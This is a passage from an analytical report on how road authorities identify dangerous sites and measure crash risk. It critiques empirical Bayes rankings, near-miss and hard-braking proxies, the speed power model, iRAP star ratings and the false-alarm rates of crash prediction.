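| Crash count | 52.7 | 239 | 2 | 95.1 |
| Excess | 49.9 | 292 | 1 | 71.8 |
| Crash rate | 28.3 | 362 | 1 | 51.7 |

The study's results are strong evidence against the crash rate but weak evidence for empirical Bayes over a plain count, though the study concludes that empirical Bayes "significantly outperformed" the other methods. The segments picked by crash rate had little more than half as many later crashes per kilometre as those picked by the other methods. But the segments with the highest plain counts later had slightly more crashes than those with the highest expected counts under empirical Bayes. When the researchers extended the list to the worst 15%, the segments picked by expected count had 8% more later crashes, but the plain count picked five of the same segments in both periods and the expected count picked four.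 The researchers don't report testing whether chance could explain these differences.

Even with the best methods, only two of the eight segments picked in the first period were picked again in the second. Random choice would give an average overlap of 0.8. An authority that rebuilt the worst eight in 2012 would therefore have spent most of its money on segments that were no longer on the list three years later, although some may have only narrowly missed it.

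### Stable lists

Montella's combined score gives the three criteria equal weight. In Toowoomba, the excess scored 27 points less than the expected count, but its segments had only 3% fewer later crashes. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the two criteria that reward stability, and 17 of the 27 points come from a single segment, because only one segment was picked twice using the excess, compared with two using the expected count.

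Stability is a poor goal in itself. An authority that ranked its roads alphabetically would pick the same ones every time and score perfectly on both method consistency and rank difference. The expected count has a similar advantage because it is partly based on traffic and road design, which change slowly. That stability is desirable when the prediction is good, but it improves the scores even when the prediction is bad.

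Site consistency is more useful because it measures real crashes. But it counts every later crash at a chosen site, including those that any road with that much traffic would have, which puts ranking by excess at a disadvantage. In Washington and Cheng's example of 20 Arizona road sections, the two with the highest expected counts had 63 crashes over the next two years, and the two with the largest excess had 47. If treatment can remove only the excess, the second pair could still be the better choice.

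Guo, Wu and Lord (2020) revised the criteria to cover more than two periods in *Generalized criteria for evaluating hotspot identification methods*. According to Khattak and colleagues, the new rank test also prevents rises and falls from cancelling out. They applied the revised criteria to urban roads and found that the expected count scored better than the excess. But the revised criteria still reward high crash counts and stable lists. To find out which measure saves the most lives, researchers would have to treat sites from competing lists and compare the number of deaths prevented.

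### Treating bends before anyone crashes

All five measures use past crashes, so many people may have to be hurt before a site reaches the top of the list. *Detecting High-Risk Accident Locations* urges road managers to move towards methods that don't require crashes to happen first. One option is to find a feature that makes crashes more likely, such as a sharp bend or an unlit crossing, and treat it across the whole network. The National Academies' *Systemic Pedestrian Safety Analysis* (2018) describes how Arizona's transport department added a risk assessment of this kind to its analysis of high-crash sites.

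The argument for treating all similar sites, rather than only those with the most crashes, is strongest when serious crashes are spread thinly. Suppose an authority has 1,000 rural bends with a total of 20 serious crashes a year, and the worst ten bends together account for one of them. Rebuilding those ten at £200,000 each would cost £2 million and might halve their crashes, preventing one every two years. For the same money, the authority could put £2,000 of warning signs at every bend. If the signs cut crashes by 20%, they would prevent four a year.

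Supporters of ranking can reply that this comparison changes the treatment as well as the sites. Signs at only the worst ten bends would cost £20,000 and prevent one crash every five years, which is £100,000 for each crash prevented per year, compared with £500,000 across the whole network. So it makes sense to start with the worst bends even if the authority plans to treat them all, especially if the money might run out.

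They can also object that a feature may be correlated with crashes without causing them. Roads with medians may be newer or better lit, so adding a median to an old road might prevent fewer crashes than a regression predicts. Such an error matters more when the authority treats every site. If the warning signs didn't work, it would have wasted £20,000 at ten bends but £2 million at a thousand.

The two approaches overlap because an empirical Bayes ranking already uses road features. At site C, where the function predicted only 0.3 crashes, the prediction had a weight (w) of 0.87. If the authority ranked roads by deaths alone, the predictions would be even smaller. Unless k were much larger for deaths, w would be close to 1 at nearly every site, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on traffic and design.

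## What can stand in for crashes, and how is it measured?

An authority that wants to act before people are harmed has to measure something other than crashes, though each kind of substitute misses some of the harm. Researchers use surrogate safety measures, such as near misses or hard-braking events, to help infer crash risk. They can get these from video of road users or from sensors in vehicles. Authorities also survey speed and behaviour, score the design of roads and count rule violations by lorry operators.

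### Two seconds from a collision

Engineers have counted near misses since the 1960s, at first by eye and now often with software that tracks people and vehicles on video. The usual measure is time to collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and path. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 10 m/s gives a time of 2 seconds. Analysts usually keep the lowest value from each encounter.

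The deceleration needed to avoid the crash is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. In this case it is 10² ÷ (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. If the driver behind looks away for one second, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s².

This second measure distinguishes between encounters with the same time to collision. Cars 2 m apart and closing at 2 m/s are one second from a collision, and so are cars 20 m apart and closing at 20 m/s. To avoid colliding, a driver needs to brake at only 1 m/s² in the first case but at 10 m/s² in the second, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road.

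Post-encroachment time, which suits paths that cross, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car passes through a spot one second after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is one second. Analysts can measure it from video without predicting anybody's path. But if the car brakes hard, stops just short of the pedestrian and then waits, the value may be several seconds, and a serious near miss will look harmless.

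Time to collision also misses some dangerous situations. Two cars 5 m apart, both travelling at 110 km/h, have no time to collision because the gap is not closing, even though the second driver could not stop in time if the first one braked. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) point out that assuming constant speed and a straight path can also lead to near misses being misjudged when vehicles turn. They instead treated each vehicle as a rectangle, projected it forward using its speed, acceleration and steering angle, and checked whether any corners would touch. They applied this method to 28 sites on a Miami boulevard, using data recorded by self-driving cars.

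Anis and colleagues also counted near misses with kerbs and central reservations, which most such studies leave out. An analyst who counts only encounters between road users will miss cases such as a driver falling asleep and hitting a tree.

### From close calls to crashes

Estimating how many crashes to expect takes more than a count of near misses. Some researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. They fit a curve to the most severe encounters and extend it to the point where the time to collision reaches zero.

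In the version called peaks over threshold, the analyst picks a low time to collision, u, and keeps only the encounters that fall below it. For each of these, the analyst calculates how far below u it fell, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the results. A crash is an encounter that falls the whole way from u to zero, so:

chance of a crash per encounter = p × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here p is the share of encounters below the threshold, σ describes how widely those encounters spread below it, and ξ describes the shape of the tail, or how quickly encounters become rarer as they get more extreme.

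Suppose a week of video at a junction shows 2,000 encounters, and 40 of them (2%) have a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The analyst estimates σ as 0.3 seconds and ξ as −0.1. The chance that one of these close calls would be a crash is (1 − 0.1 × 1.5 ÷ 0.3)^10, or 0.5^10, which is about 1 in 1,000. The chance for any encounter is 2% of that, or about 1 in 50,000. With 100,000 encounters a year, the junction should have about two crashes a year.

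That answer depends heavily on ξ. If σ stays the same, small changes in ξ have these effects:

| Shape of the tail (ξ) | Chance that a close call is a crash | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 13.5 |
| −0.05 | 0.32% | 6.3 |
| −0.10 | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A negative ξ puts a limit on how severe an encounter can be. At −0.2 the limit is exactly 1.5 seconds below the threshold, so the formula gives crashes a probability of zero. Forty close calls would give ξ a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to rule out any row of the table. Estimating ξ to within ±0.03 would take about 3,500 close calls, or 21 months of video. That is much quicker than waiting 300 years for deaths, but much longer than the week of filming that might seem sufficient.

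The method also assumes that the threshold is in the right place. If it is too high, ordinary encounters distort the curve, and if it is too low, few cases remain. The encounters must also be independent, but pedestrians often cross in groups, and one car may have a close call with all of them. Analysts therefore usually keep only the worst encounter from each cluster.

The hardest assumption to check is that crashes are simply more extreme near misses. Most people in a near miss saw the danger and reacted. A driver who is reading a message may not react at all, so a curve fitted to alert drivers could underestimate crashes involving distracted ones.

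Another method is to divide the recording into blocks of time, take the worst encounter from each, and fit a different kind of curve to those encounters. Anis and colleagues chose this method because it avoids a subjective threshold, though the analyst still has to choose the length of the blocks. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) lists problems that were still open after more than two decades of such work, including how to pick the extreme encounters, how many to collect and which near-miss measure to use.

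### Four hours at an Athens crossing

In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues tried several of these methods on four hours of video from a pedestrian crossing in Athens. Their software found 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. After they removed overlapping encounters, 2,348 remained, and 54 of those fell below a threshold of about one second.

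The crossing had 0.571 recorded pedestrian crashes a year, equivalent to four crashes in seven years. The generalised Pareto model estimated 0.572, a block-based model 1.9, and a third kind of model 0.17, so the highest estimate was 11 times the lowest. Kalantari and colleagues nevertheless describe the estimates as stable and consistent across models.

The close match between 0.572 and 0.571 is not independent evidence for the Pareto model. That model put 2.1% of encounters at a "crash-relevant" level of severity, which would mean about 50 crashes in the four hours of video if all of those encounters were crashes. The researchers therefore converted the percentages into yearly crashes by "anchor calibration", which aligns them with recorded crashes. In all three models, the yearly figure is about 27 times the risk estimate, so the researchers appear to have chosen the multiplier to make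 the Pareto model fit. A fair test would use the same multiplier at a second crossing and compare the result with the crashes there.

### Hard braking

Cars and phones travel almost everywhere, including the many places that cameras don't cover. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (Liu, Racz and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google researchers detected hard braking from both cars and phones. They counted a hard-braking event when a car's wheel speed fell at 5 m/s² or more, which is a loss of at least 18 km/h per second.

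Wheel speed was available only for drivers who had connected their phone to the car through Android Auto, which shows phone apps on the dashboard screen. Data from a phone alone is harder to interpret because dropping the phone produces a sharp acceleration even if the car is moving smoothly. A simple rule based on the phone's accelerometer did slightly worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model on drivers for whom they had both kinds of data. Whenever a phone recorded a large acceleration, the model used five seconds of the phone's motion and GPS speed readings to predict whether the wheels had slowed sharply. At one setting, it found 60% of the real hard-braking events, and 87% of the events it flagged were real. Out of 1,000 real events, it would find 600 and also flag about 90 false ones. A stricter setting would find only 200 and flag about 8 false ones. These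 rates apply only to movements large enough to trigger the phone's recorder.

An analyst then divides the number of events on a road by the distance that the sampled vehicles drove there. Twelve events in 40,000 km is a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 km. A quiet road with one event in 200 km has a rate of 5 per 1,000 km, but a single startled driver could have caused that one event.

The phone model let the researchers use 22 times as much driving data as Android Auto alone provided, but everyone in the sample was navigating with Google Maps. Drivers on a familiar commute often don't use navigation, so a road to an airport may be better covered than a road to a factory. The researchers checked for bias by comparing braking rates from phones with those from Android Auto, and the correlation was above 0.5 in all five American regions they studied. Two groups of Google Maps users therefore tend to brake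 hard on the same roads, but the comparison doesn't test whether other drivers do too.

They also tested whether the model worked equally well in richer and poorer areas, and found almost no difference after adjusting for how common hard braking was in each. But a detector that is equally accurate everywhere can still receive much less data from places where fewer people use the app.

Hard-braking thresholds differ between suppliers, so an authority cannot safely combine their counts. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), Google's comparison of hard braking with recorded crashes, describes its threshold only as "predefined".

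Hard-braking data also misses drivers who never brake because they are drunk or asleep. It captures danger to cyclists and pedestrians only when a driver in the sample brakes hard for them. If a cyclist swerves into a kerb to avoid a car and the driver continues without braking, the car's hard-braking data won't show the incident.

### Phone handling and speeding

An app can also estimate how often drivers handle their phones, for example by checking whether the phone moves in someone's hand while the car is moving. It can detect speeding by comparing the car's GPS speed with the limit on a digital map, if the map is up to date. Telling a driver from a passenger is harder, because both phones travel at the same speed.

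The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices, argues for wider use of such data in its *Data-Driven Action Plan for Safer Roads*. The report also carries the name of Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which supplies the data, so it is partly a vendor's case for its own product.

To address doubts about the sample, the report cites a 2024 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Drivers in the company's data handled their phones on a third of trips and actively used them for 2.4% of driving time. GHSA reports that this closely matched trends in the federal roadside survey. Even a close national match would not show that the sample is reliable on one rural road, where the data may come from a few dozen people.

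Many drivers install such apps to get cheaper insurance. They know that someone is scoring them, so they may drive more carefully or leave the phone at home. People who expect a bad score have a reason not to sign up.

The evidence that these signals indicate risk comes largely from insurers. According to GHSA, drivers who braked hard most often had expected insurance losses 103% higher than those who did so least often, and excessive speeding raised predicted losses by 71%. But a driver who often dents bumpers in car parks could cost an insurer as much as one who is likely to injure a pedestrian, and a model trained on insurance losses would treat them alike.

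### A 5% cut in speed

Speed has a clearer connection with death than most stand-ins because it affects both the chance of a crash and its severity. In the power model, a change in average speed multiplies the number of accidents by the same ratio raised to a fixed power:

accidents after = accidents before × (speed after ÷ speed before)^n

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson proposed an exponent n of 4 for fatal accidents, 3 for fatal and serious accidents together, and 2 for all injury accidents. He based these values on the laws of physics and tested the model in his thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). If average speed on a road falls by 5%, say from 60 to 57 mph, fatal accidents should fall by about 19%, to 0.95⁴ of their former number.

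Deaths should fall slightly more than fatal accidents, because each crash also kills fewer people at lower speeds. For a speed ratio r, Nilsson's formula for deaths is r⁴F + r⁸(D − F), where F is the original number of fatal accidents and D the original number of deaths. If 100 fatal accidents had killed 110 people, a 5% cut in speed would reduce deaths to about 88 (81.5 + 6.6), a fall of 20%.

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, reviewed newer studies to see whether safer cars had weakened that relationship. They included only changes in speed limits or enforcement, and left out road humps and similar works because these could affect safety in other ways. Their data therefore show what happened when authorities changed speeds, which is better evidence for policy than a comparison of fast and slow roads.

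They found the relation was still strong. A simple pooled average of the studies gave an exponent of 4.4 for deaths, and curves fitted to the same studies gave 5.5 to 6.7. An alternative, the exponential model, also fitted well. It multiplies deaths by e^(0.08 × change in speed in km/h), so the effect depends on the change in km/h rather than the percentage change.

| Relation | Outcome | Fall when average speed falls by 5% |
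|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, n = 2 | Injury accidents | 10% |
| Nilsson, n = 3 | Fatal and serious accidents | 14% |
| Nilsson, n = 4 | Fatal accidents | 19% |
| Elvik and colleagues, n = 4.4 | Deaths | 20% |
| Elvik and colleagues, n = 5.5 to 6.7 | Deaths | 25% to 29% |
| Exponential, from 100 km/h | Deaths | 33% |
| Exponential, from 50 km/h | Deaths | 18% |

The higher estimates warrant caution because Elvik and colleagues had only 18 results for deaths, and the largest exponents came from the fastest roads. Those exponents imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which the researchers call implausible.

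The power model is also doubtful at low speeds. In *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, Elvik (2013) notes that it predicts the same percentage fall in fatal accidents when traffic slows from 20 to 15 km/h as when it slows from 100 to 75, although few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone. For injury accidents, he found exponents above 3 where initial speeds were above 80 km/h, but mostly below 2 where they were 70 km/h or less. His 2009 review of 115 studies, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, also found smaller effects in urban areas. A program that used an exponent of 4 everywhere would overestimate the benefit of slowing town traffic and could divert money from faster rural roads.

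The exponent of 3 is the most relevant for KSI because serious injuries far outnumber deaths. With it, average speeds would have to fall by nearly 30% to reach Britain's 65% target through speed alone.

Speed is easy to measure precisely. If drivers' speeds have a standard deviation of 10 km/h, a detector needs about 1,500 vehicles to estimate the average to within 0.5 km/h, and a busy road carries that many in an hour or two. But average speed does not show who is on the road. When a school opens on a street, the average speed can stay the same while the number of children at risk rises sharply.

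Britain's indicator is the share of traffic within the speed limit, whereas the power model uses average speed. Suppose 100 drivers pass a camera in a 30 mph zone. If ten of them slow from 31 to 30 mph, the share within the limit rises by ten percentage points, but average speed falls by only 0.1 mph. If ten instead slow from 50 to 31 mph, which would prevent far more harm, average speed falls by 1.9 mph but the share does not change.

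### Seat belts and sobriety in Sweden and the EU

Speed is one of several conditions that governments monitor as safety performance indicators. Unlike Britain's Appendix A, Sweden's approach sets a target level for each main indicator. For 2020, the Swedish Transport Administration aimed for 80% of traffic on state roads to be within the speed limit, 99% of front-seat car occupants to wear a belt, and 99.9% of traffic to have a sober driver. The agency compares progress with the required levels every year, so officials can see which condition is slowing progress before the effect shows up in the number of deaths.

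To turn an indicator into an estimate of lives saved, an analyst needs to know how much the behaviour changes the risk of death. Suppose a seat belt halves that risk and wearing rises from 95% to 97%. If belted and unbelted people are in equally dangerous crashes, deaths will fall by about 2%. If the remaining 3% include many of the drunk and fast drivers, as seems likely, they are also the people a belt would help most, and the estimate will be wrong for them.

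Sobriety is harder to measure. An increase of only 0.1 percentage points in the share of drivers who are sober, from 99.8% to 99.9%, halves the amount of drunk driving. In a random test of 10,000 drivers, the police would expect to find 20 drunk drivers at the first level and 10 at the second, so chance could easily hide the improvement or suggest one that didn't happen. Police also tend to test where they expect to catch drunk drivers, which helps enforcement but makes the sample useless for estimating the national share unless analysts correct for it.

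The European Commission has eight indicators for EU member states. They cover speeding, seat belts and child seats, helmets, alcohol, phone use, the safety ratings of new cars, the safety of roads, and how quickly emergency services arrive. Most are percentages of people or travel that meet a standard, which makes countries easier to compare. The comparison is less fair for alcohol, because the Commission counts drivers within the legal limit and the limits differ. A driver with 0.4 grams of alcohol per litre of blood is within the limit in Germany but over it in Sweden.

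### What goes into a star

A road's design is attractive to score because it changes slowly and an authority controls it directly. To give a road an iRAP star rating, a trained coder typically watches video of it and records about 50 features for every 100 metres. These include lane width, the sharpness of bends, the distance to trees or poles, and whether there are barriers, footpaths and crossings.

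For each type of crash, a formula multiplies factors for how likely the crash is, how severe it would be, how fast traffic moves and how much traffic there is. Adding the results for all crash types gives a risk score, which determines the star rating. For car occupants, a score below 2.5 gets five stars, 5 to 12.5 gets three, and 22.5 or more gets one. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have separate ratings, because a barrier that protects drivers does little for someone crossing on foot.

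Suppose a rural road has risk scores of 8 for cars leaving the road, 4 for head-on crashes and 2 for crashes at junctions. The total of 14 earns two stars. A roadside barrier that halves the first score would cut the total to 10, and the road would gain a star. A cheaper treatment that cut the total to 13 would reduce the risk but leave the road at two stars. Decimal star ratings show such changes within a band.

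Companies now use machine vision, software that recognises objects in images, to code some of these features. This makes surveys cheaper, but small errors add up. If software identified each of 50 features correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 22% of the 100-metre sections would be free of mistakes. Many of those mistakes would hardly change a rating. A consistent error is more dangerous. For example, failing to detect barriers hidden by long grass would lower the ratings of rural roads across a whole region. A software update could then raise those ratings even though the roads hadn't changed.

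The Department for Transport is considering a traffic-weighted average of decimal road ratings. None of the department's current indicators measures road design. Much of the data for the new measure already exists. According to iRAP's *Great Britain's New Road Safety Strategy Released*, iRAP's British partners have star-rated 48,000 km of roads and road designs, and National Highways repeats its survey every five years.

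National Highways already has a simpler measure, the share of travel on roads with at least three stars. Its target for 2020 was 90%, and iRAP reports that it achieved 96%. That leaves the share little room to improve, and it is the same whether a road has 3.0 stars or 4.9. A decimal average would reflect improvements at every level.

Weighting star ratings by traffic accounts for how many people use each road. Suppose a region has 10 miles of motorway with 4.2 stars and 20 miles of rural road with 2.1 stars. The average by length is 2.8. If people drive 100 million miles a year on the motorway and 5 million on the rural road, the traffic-weighted average is 4.1, which better reflects the road design a typical driver experiences.

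The weighting also means the rural road barely affects the average. Raising its rating by a full star would add less than 0.05, the same as raising the motorway's by a twentieth of a star. An algorithm that maximised the average would therefore favour small improvements to busy roads unless the rural scheme was much cheaper. The average could also miss the danger to pedestrians, because weighting by motor traffic does not count people on foot, even if hundreds use a pavement beside a quiet road. The department's brief description does not specify which road users' ratings it would average.

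Star ratings account for drivers' speed but no other behaviour, so a road with many drunk drivers can still rate well. Crash records can reveal problems that star ratings miss. The government has also used these records, choosing the 50 local A-roads in its £200 million Safer Roads Fund from the Road Safety Foundation's maps of crash risk.

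## Does the proxy predict where people will be hurt?

A proxy that misses some harm can still be useful if it helps an authority find the roads where more people will be hurt. Predictive validity is how well a proxy identifies the places, drivers or firms that later have more of the real outcome. Researchers can test it much as they test crash rankings, by ranking roads on the proxy in one period and counting deaths and serious injuries in the next. The test should use roads whose data were not used to build the model, because a model can fit chance patterns in the data it was built on. The ranking should also predict better than one based on traffic alone, since busy roads tend to have both higher proxy counts and more injuries.

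Studies rarely come close to answering this question. *A Review of Surrogate Safety Measures Uses in Historical Crash Investigations* lists 34 studies that compared braking, near misses or similar measures with crash records. Only four looked specifically at crashes involving cyclists or pedestrians, and only two at severe or fatal crashes. One study compared three hours of video with six years of crashes.

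### A month of braking and ten years of crashes

In Google's study, one of the largest of this kind, Li and colleagues compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto in September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. The data covered about 166,000 road segments and 1.7 million crashes. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), Google's summary of the work, gives the braking threshold as 3 m/s², a loss of about 11 km/h per second. Google's earlier phone study used 5 m/s², so the newer count includes many firm stops that were not emergencies.

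The researchers fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. It multiplies the vehicle-miles driven on each segment by a crash rate, which depends on the braking rate and on features such as road type, lanes and ramps:

expected crashes = vehicle-miles × e^(b × log of braking rate + effects of other features)

The coefficient b was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, as the title of the results table suggests, doubling the braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2^b, which means 17% more crashes in Virginia (95% interval 14% to 21%) and 1.4% more in California (0.4% to 2.4%). Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments in California, even a tiny association would be. By comparison, Californian segments with a ramp had about 3.5 times the crash rate of otherwise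 similar segments, and an authority can find ramps on a map without any braking data.

Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference between the states. An authority elsewhere would not know which coefficient to expect.

The relationship looks stronger in the study's charts than in its coefficients. The charts sort the segments of each road type into ten groups by braking rate, and the average crash rate rises fairly steadily from group to group. However, each group of Californian local roads would contain about 4,800 segments, so the averages could rise smoothly even if braking predicted crashes poorly on any single road. Segments with no hard braking also had a slightly higher crash rate than those with a little. The researchers explain that these roads usually had too little traffic for hard braking to be recorded during the study period,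 so a zero may mean missing data rather than a safe road.

Braking rates are also hard to compare between types of road. California's local roads had about ten times as much hard braking per mile as its freeways, but only 1.5 times the crash rate. An authority that ranked all its roads together by braking would put far too many local roads at the top.

Google's main argument for hard braking is that it covers more of the road network, with 18 times as many segments having hard braking as had reported crashes. This ratio appears to come from comparing one month of braking with single months of crashes. Over the full ten years, the segments in the regression averaged about ten crashes each, so an authority that used its whole crash record would have far fewer segments with no reported crashes.

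Arora and Li use the example of a merge between two Californian freeways that had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Its hard-braking rate was about 70 times the average for the state's freeways, and they say this match validates hard braking as "a reliable proxy". But under their own coefficient for California, 70 times as much braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes. They present the merge as the Californian freeway segment with the highest crash rate, so they seem to have chosen it for its crashes and then checked its braking. The merge was among the roughly 1,000 segments in the top 1% for braking. Arora and Li don't report how many of the others also had bad crash records, which an authority would need to know to judge whether hard braking identifies dangerous roads.

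The study leaves four other things untested:

- **Deaths.** The model counts crashes of any severity together.
- **Future crashes.** The braking data come from the end of the period that the crash records cover. Li and colleagues accept that this limits the result to things that change slowly, such as road layout. It also means that crashes could have affected the braking, for example if an authority put a speed camera on a bad road and drivers now brake for it.
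- **New roads.** The researchers report no predictions for segments that they had kept out of the regression.
- **People outside cars.** There are no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists.

### Predicted and recorded crashes

Some near-miss studies are tested on a harder task, predicting the number of crashes. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the drivers with a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They ran the morning peak hour five times at each junction and used extreme value theory to estimate the number of crashes from the simulated near misses.

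Police had recorded 17 crashes between vehicles at the five junctions in three years. When the researchers fitted the near misses from each of the five runs separately and averaged the results, all five junctions' predictions fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate. When they pooled the near misses from all the runs before fitting, only three predictions did, and the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

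Scoring five out of five is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the intervals are very wide. The junction with one crash in three years could have had a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five, and guessing one a year would have had a smaller average error (0.53) than either version of the model (0.61 and 0.56). But nobody could choose those guesses without seeing the crash records, which the model didn't use. The model also identified the junction with the most crashes. It could therefore help compare designs for a junction that hasn't been built yet.

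Some of the simulated cars collided, at a rate equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year at a junction where police recorded fewer than three. The model's training data contained many near misses but probably very few crashes, so it had few examples from which to learn how crashes happen.

Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, filmed nine junctions in Dhaka for two hours each. Police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes there in five years (95% interval about 25 to 50). The researchers' preferred model, fitted to near misses, estimated 41. Estimates from their six other models ranged from 0 to 698. The model that estimated 566 fitted the near misses almost exactly as well as the preferred one, so a model's fit to near misses did not indicate whether its crash estimate was accurate.

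Even the preferred model estimated 388,392 crashes with the standard formula. The estimate fell to 41 when the researchers first subtracted a baseline for the risks that Dhaka's pedestrians habitually take, using a cutoff of 1.45 standard deviations that they chose themselves. They advise anyone using the method elsewhere to choose a cutoff for local conditions. If choosing one requires years of crash records, the method loses much of its advantage.

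Near-miss counts were also a poor guide to which Dhaka junctions had more crashes. The junction with the most crashes (eight) had the third-fewest near misses, and the rank correlation across all nine junctions was only about 0.2. With so few crashes at each junction, the true correlation could be stronger than the measured one.

Johnsson, Laureshyn and Dágostino (2021), in *Validation of surrogate measures of safety*, reduced that problem by comparing near misses with expected crashes. They estimated expected crashes with a model based on 166 similar junctions, then filmed cyclists and turning vehicles at nine junctions in Scandinavia for at least 24 hours each. Junctions with more expected crashes had more near misses. But near misses also depend on how often cyclists and turning vehicles meet, and the researchers thought this might explain the whole correlation. If so, an authority could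 learn as much by counting those meetings. Once the researchers allowed for the number of meetings, time to collision with a threshold of 3 to 4 seconds gave the best results.

The study used only nine junctions because a larger project had failed. Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, describes three weeks of filming at 26 junctions in seven European countries. The countries' crash records were not comparable, so the team could not use them to validate near misses as a proxy for crashes.

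### Half a century of argument

Researchers have disagreed for about 50 years about whether near misses, which engineers call conflicts, predict accidents. Oppe (1977), in *Traffic conflict analysis, a road safety research technique*, found no substantial relation between conflicts and accidents in the literature, although serious conflicts were more closely related to accidents. *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a 1984 thesis, was more positive, reporting a rank correlation of 0.79 between conflicts per vehicle and accidents per vehicle. That figure comes from only eight junctions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

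The thesis reached 0.79 only by leaving out rear-end conflicts, which were very common but led to few reported injury accidents. In a test at eight junctions described in *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), hard braking correlated strongly with rear-end crashes, especially when it occurred more than 400 feet before the stop line. If hard braking mostly predicts rear-end crashes, an authority that uses it to reduce deaths and serious injuries could target the wrong junctions.

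Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, proposed a statistical measure to settle such disputes. They judge a technique by how accurately it estimates the expected number of crashes: it should be right on average, with small errors. This makes validity a matter of degree and allows a fair comparison with estimates from crash records. If a junction averages four crashes a year, an estimate from a three-year record will typically be off by about 1.2 crashes a year through chance alone. If a few days of filming gave an estimate with a typical error of 1 crash a year, that method would be slightly more accurate and much faster.

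Feng Guo, one of the researchers on Google's study, and other colleagues proposed a different test for whether near-crashes can be used to study distracted driving. As Li and colleagues restate it, near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Google's study tests only the correlation. Experts would have to investigate individual crashes to check the causes. They might find, for example, that sudden queues cause both hard braking and rear-end crashes, but that hard braking doesn't share a cause with crashes in which nobody brakes.

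A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A count of passing cars might predict crashes accurately enough to pass Hauer and Garder's test, but it would fail Guo's first condition because a passing car is not a narrowly avoided crash. Accuracy is enough for an authority that only wants to know where crashes will happen. Whether the proxy and crashes share the same causes matters more once the authority tries to reduce the proxy itself.

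In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group from Google's, take a third position. They argue that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but not for measuring absolute risk. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with location, threshold and study design.

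A ranking is enough for an authority that has money for ten junctions and wants to choose among similar ones. The authority cannot use it to judge whether a £1 million scheme would prevent enough injuries to be worth the cost. The Dhaka estimates, which ran from 0 to 698 crashes, support the warning about absolute risk. There is less evidence that near misses rank places well. Ranking places is also harder than ranking encounters, because a junction with many very close encounters may have slow traffic that seldom injures anyone. Johnsson points out that the most common measures do not account for how badly a collision would have hurt the people involved.

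### 999 false alarms

Some programs try to predict when a crash will happen as well as where. Suppose one checks 100 road segments every day for 100 days, and crashes happen on 10 of those 10,000 segment-days. The program raises an alarm on 80% of the segment-days with a crash and on 10% of those without one.

| | Crash | No crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 999 | 1,007 |
| No alarm | 2 | 8,991 | 8,993 |
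| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The program is right on 8,999 segment-days, so its developer could advertise 90% accuracy. But only 8 of its 1,007 alarms are right, less than 1%. A program that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 99.9%.

A crash is still more likely after an alarm (about 1 in 126) than overall (1 in 1,000), which might justify a message on an electronic sign but probably not a police patrol. The program would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.08%, and still detect eight crashes, for half its alarms to be right.

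The choice of test data can hide this problem. If the developer tested the same program on equal numbers of segment-days with and without crashes, about 89% of its alarms would be right. Developers can reasonably train a model on a balanced sample, but they should test it on data where crashes are as rare as on the road. Another popular measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen segment-day with a crash higher than a randomly chosen one without. It doesn't depend on how rare crashes are, so a model can have a high AUC even when almost all its alarms are false.

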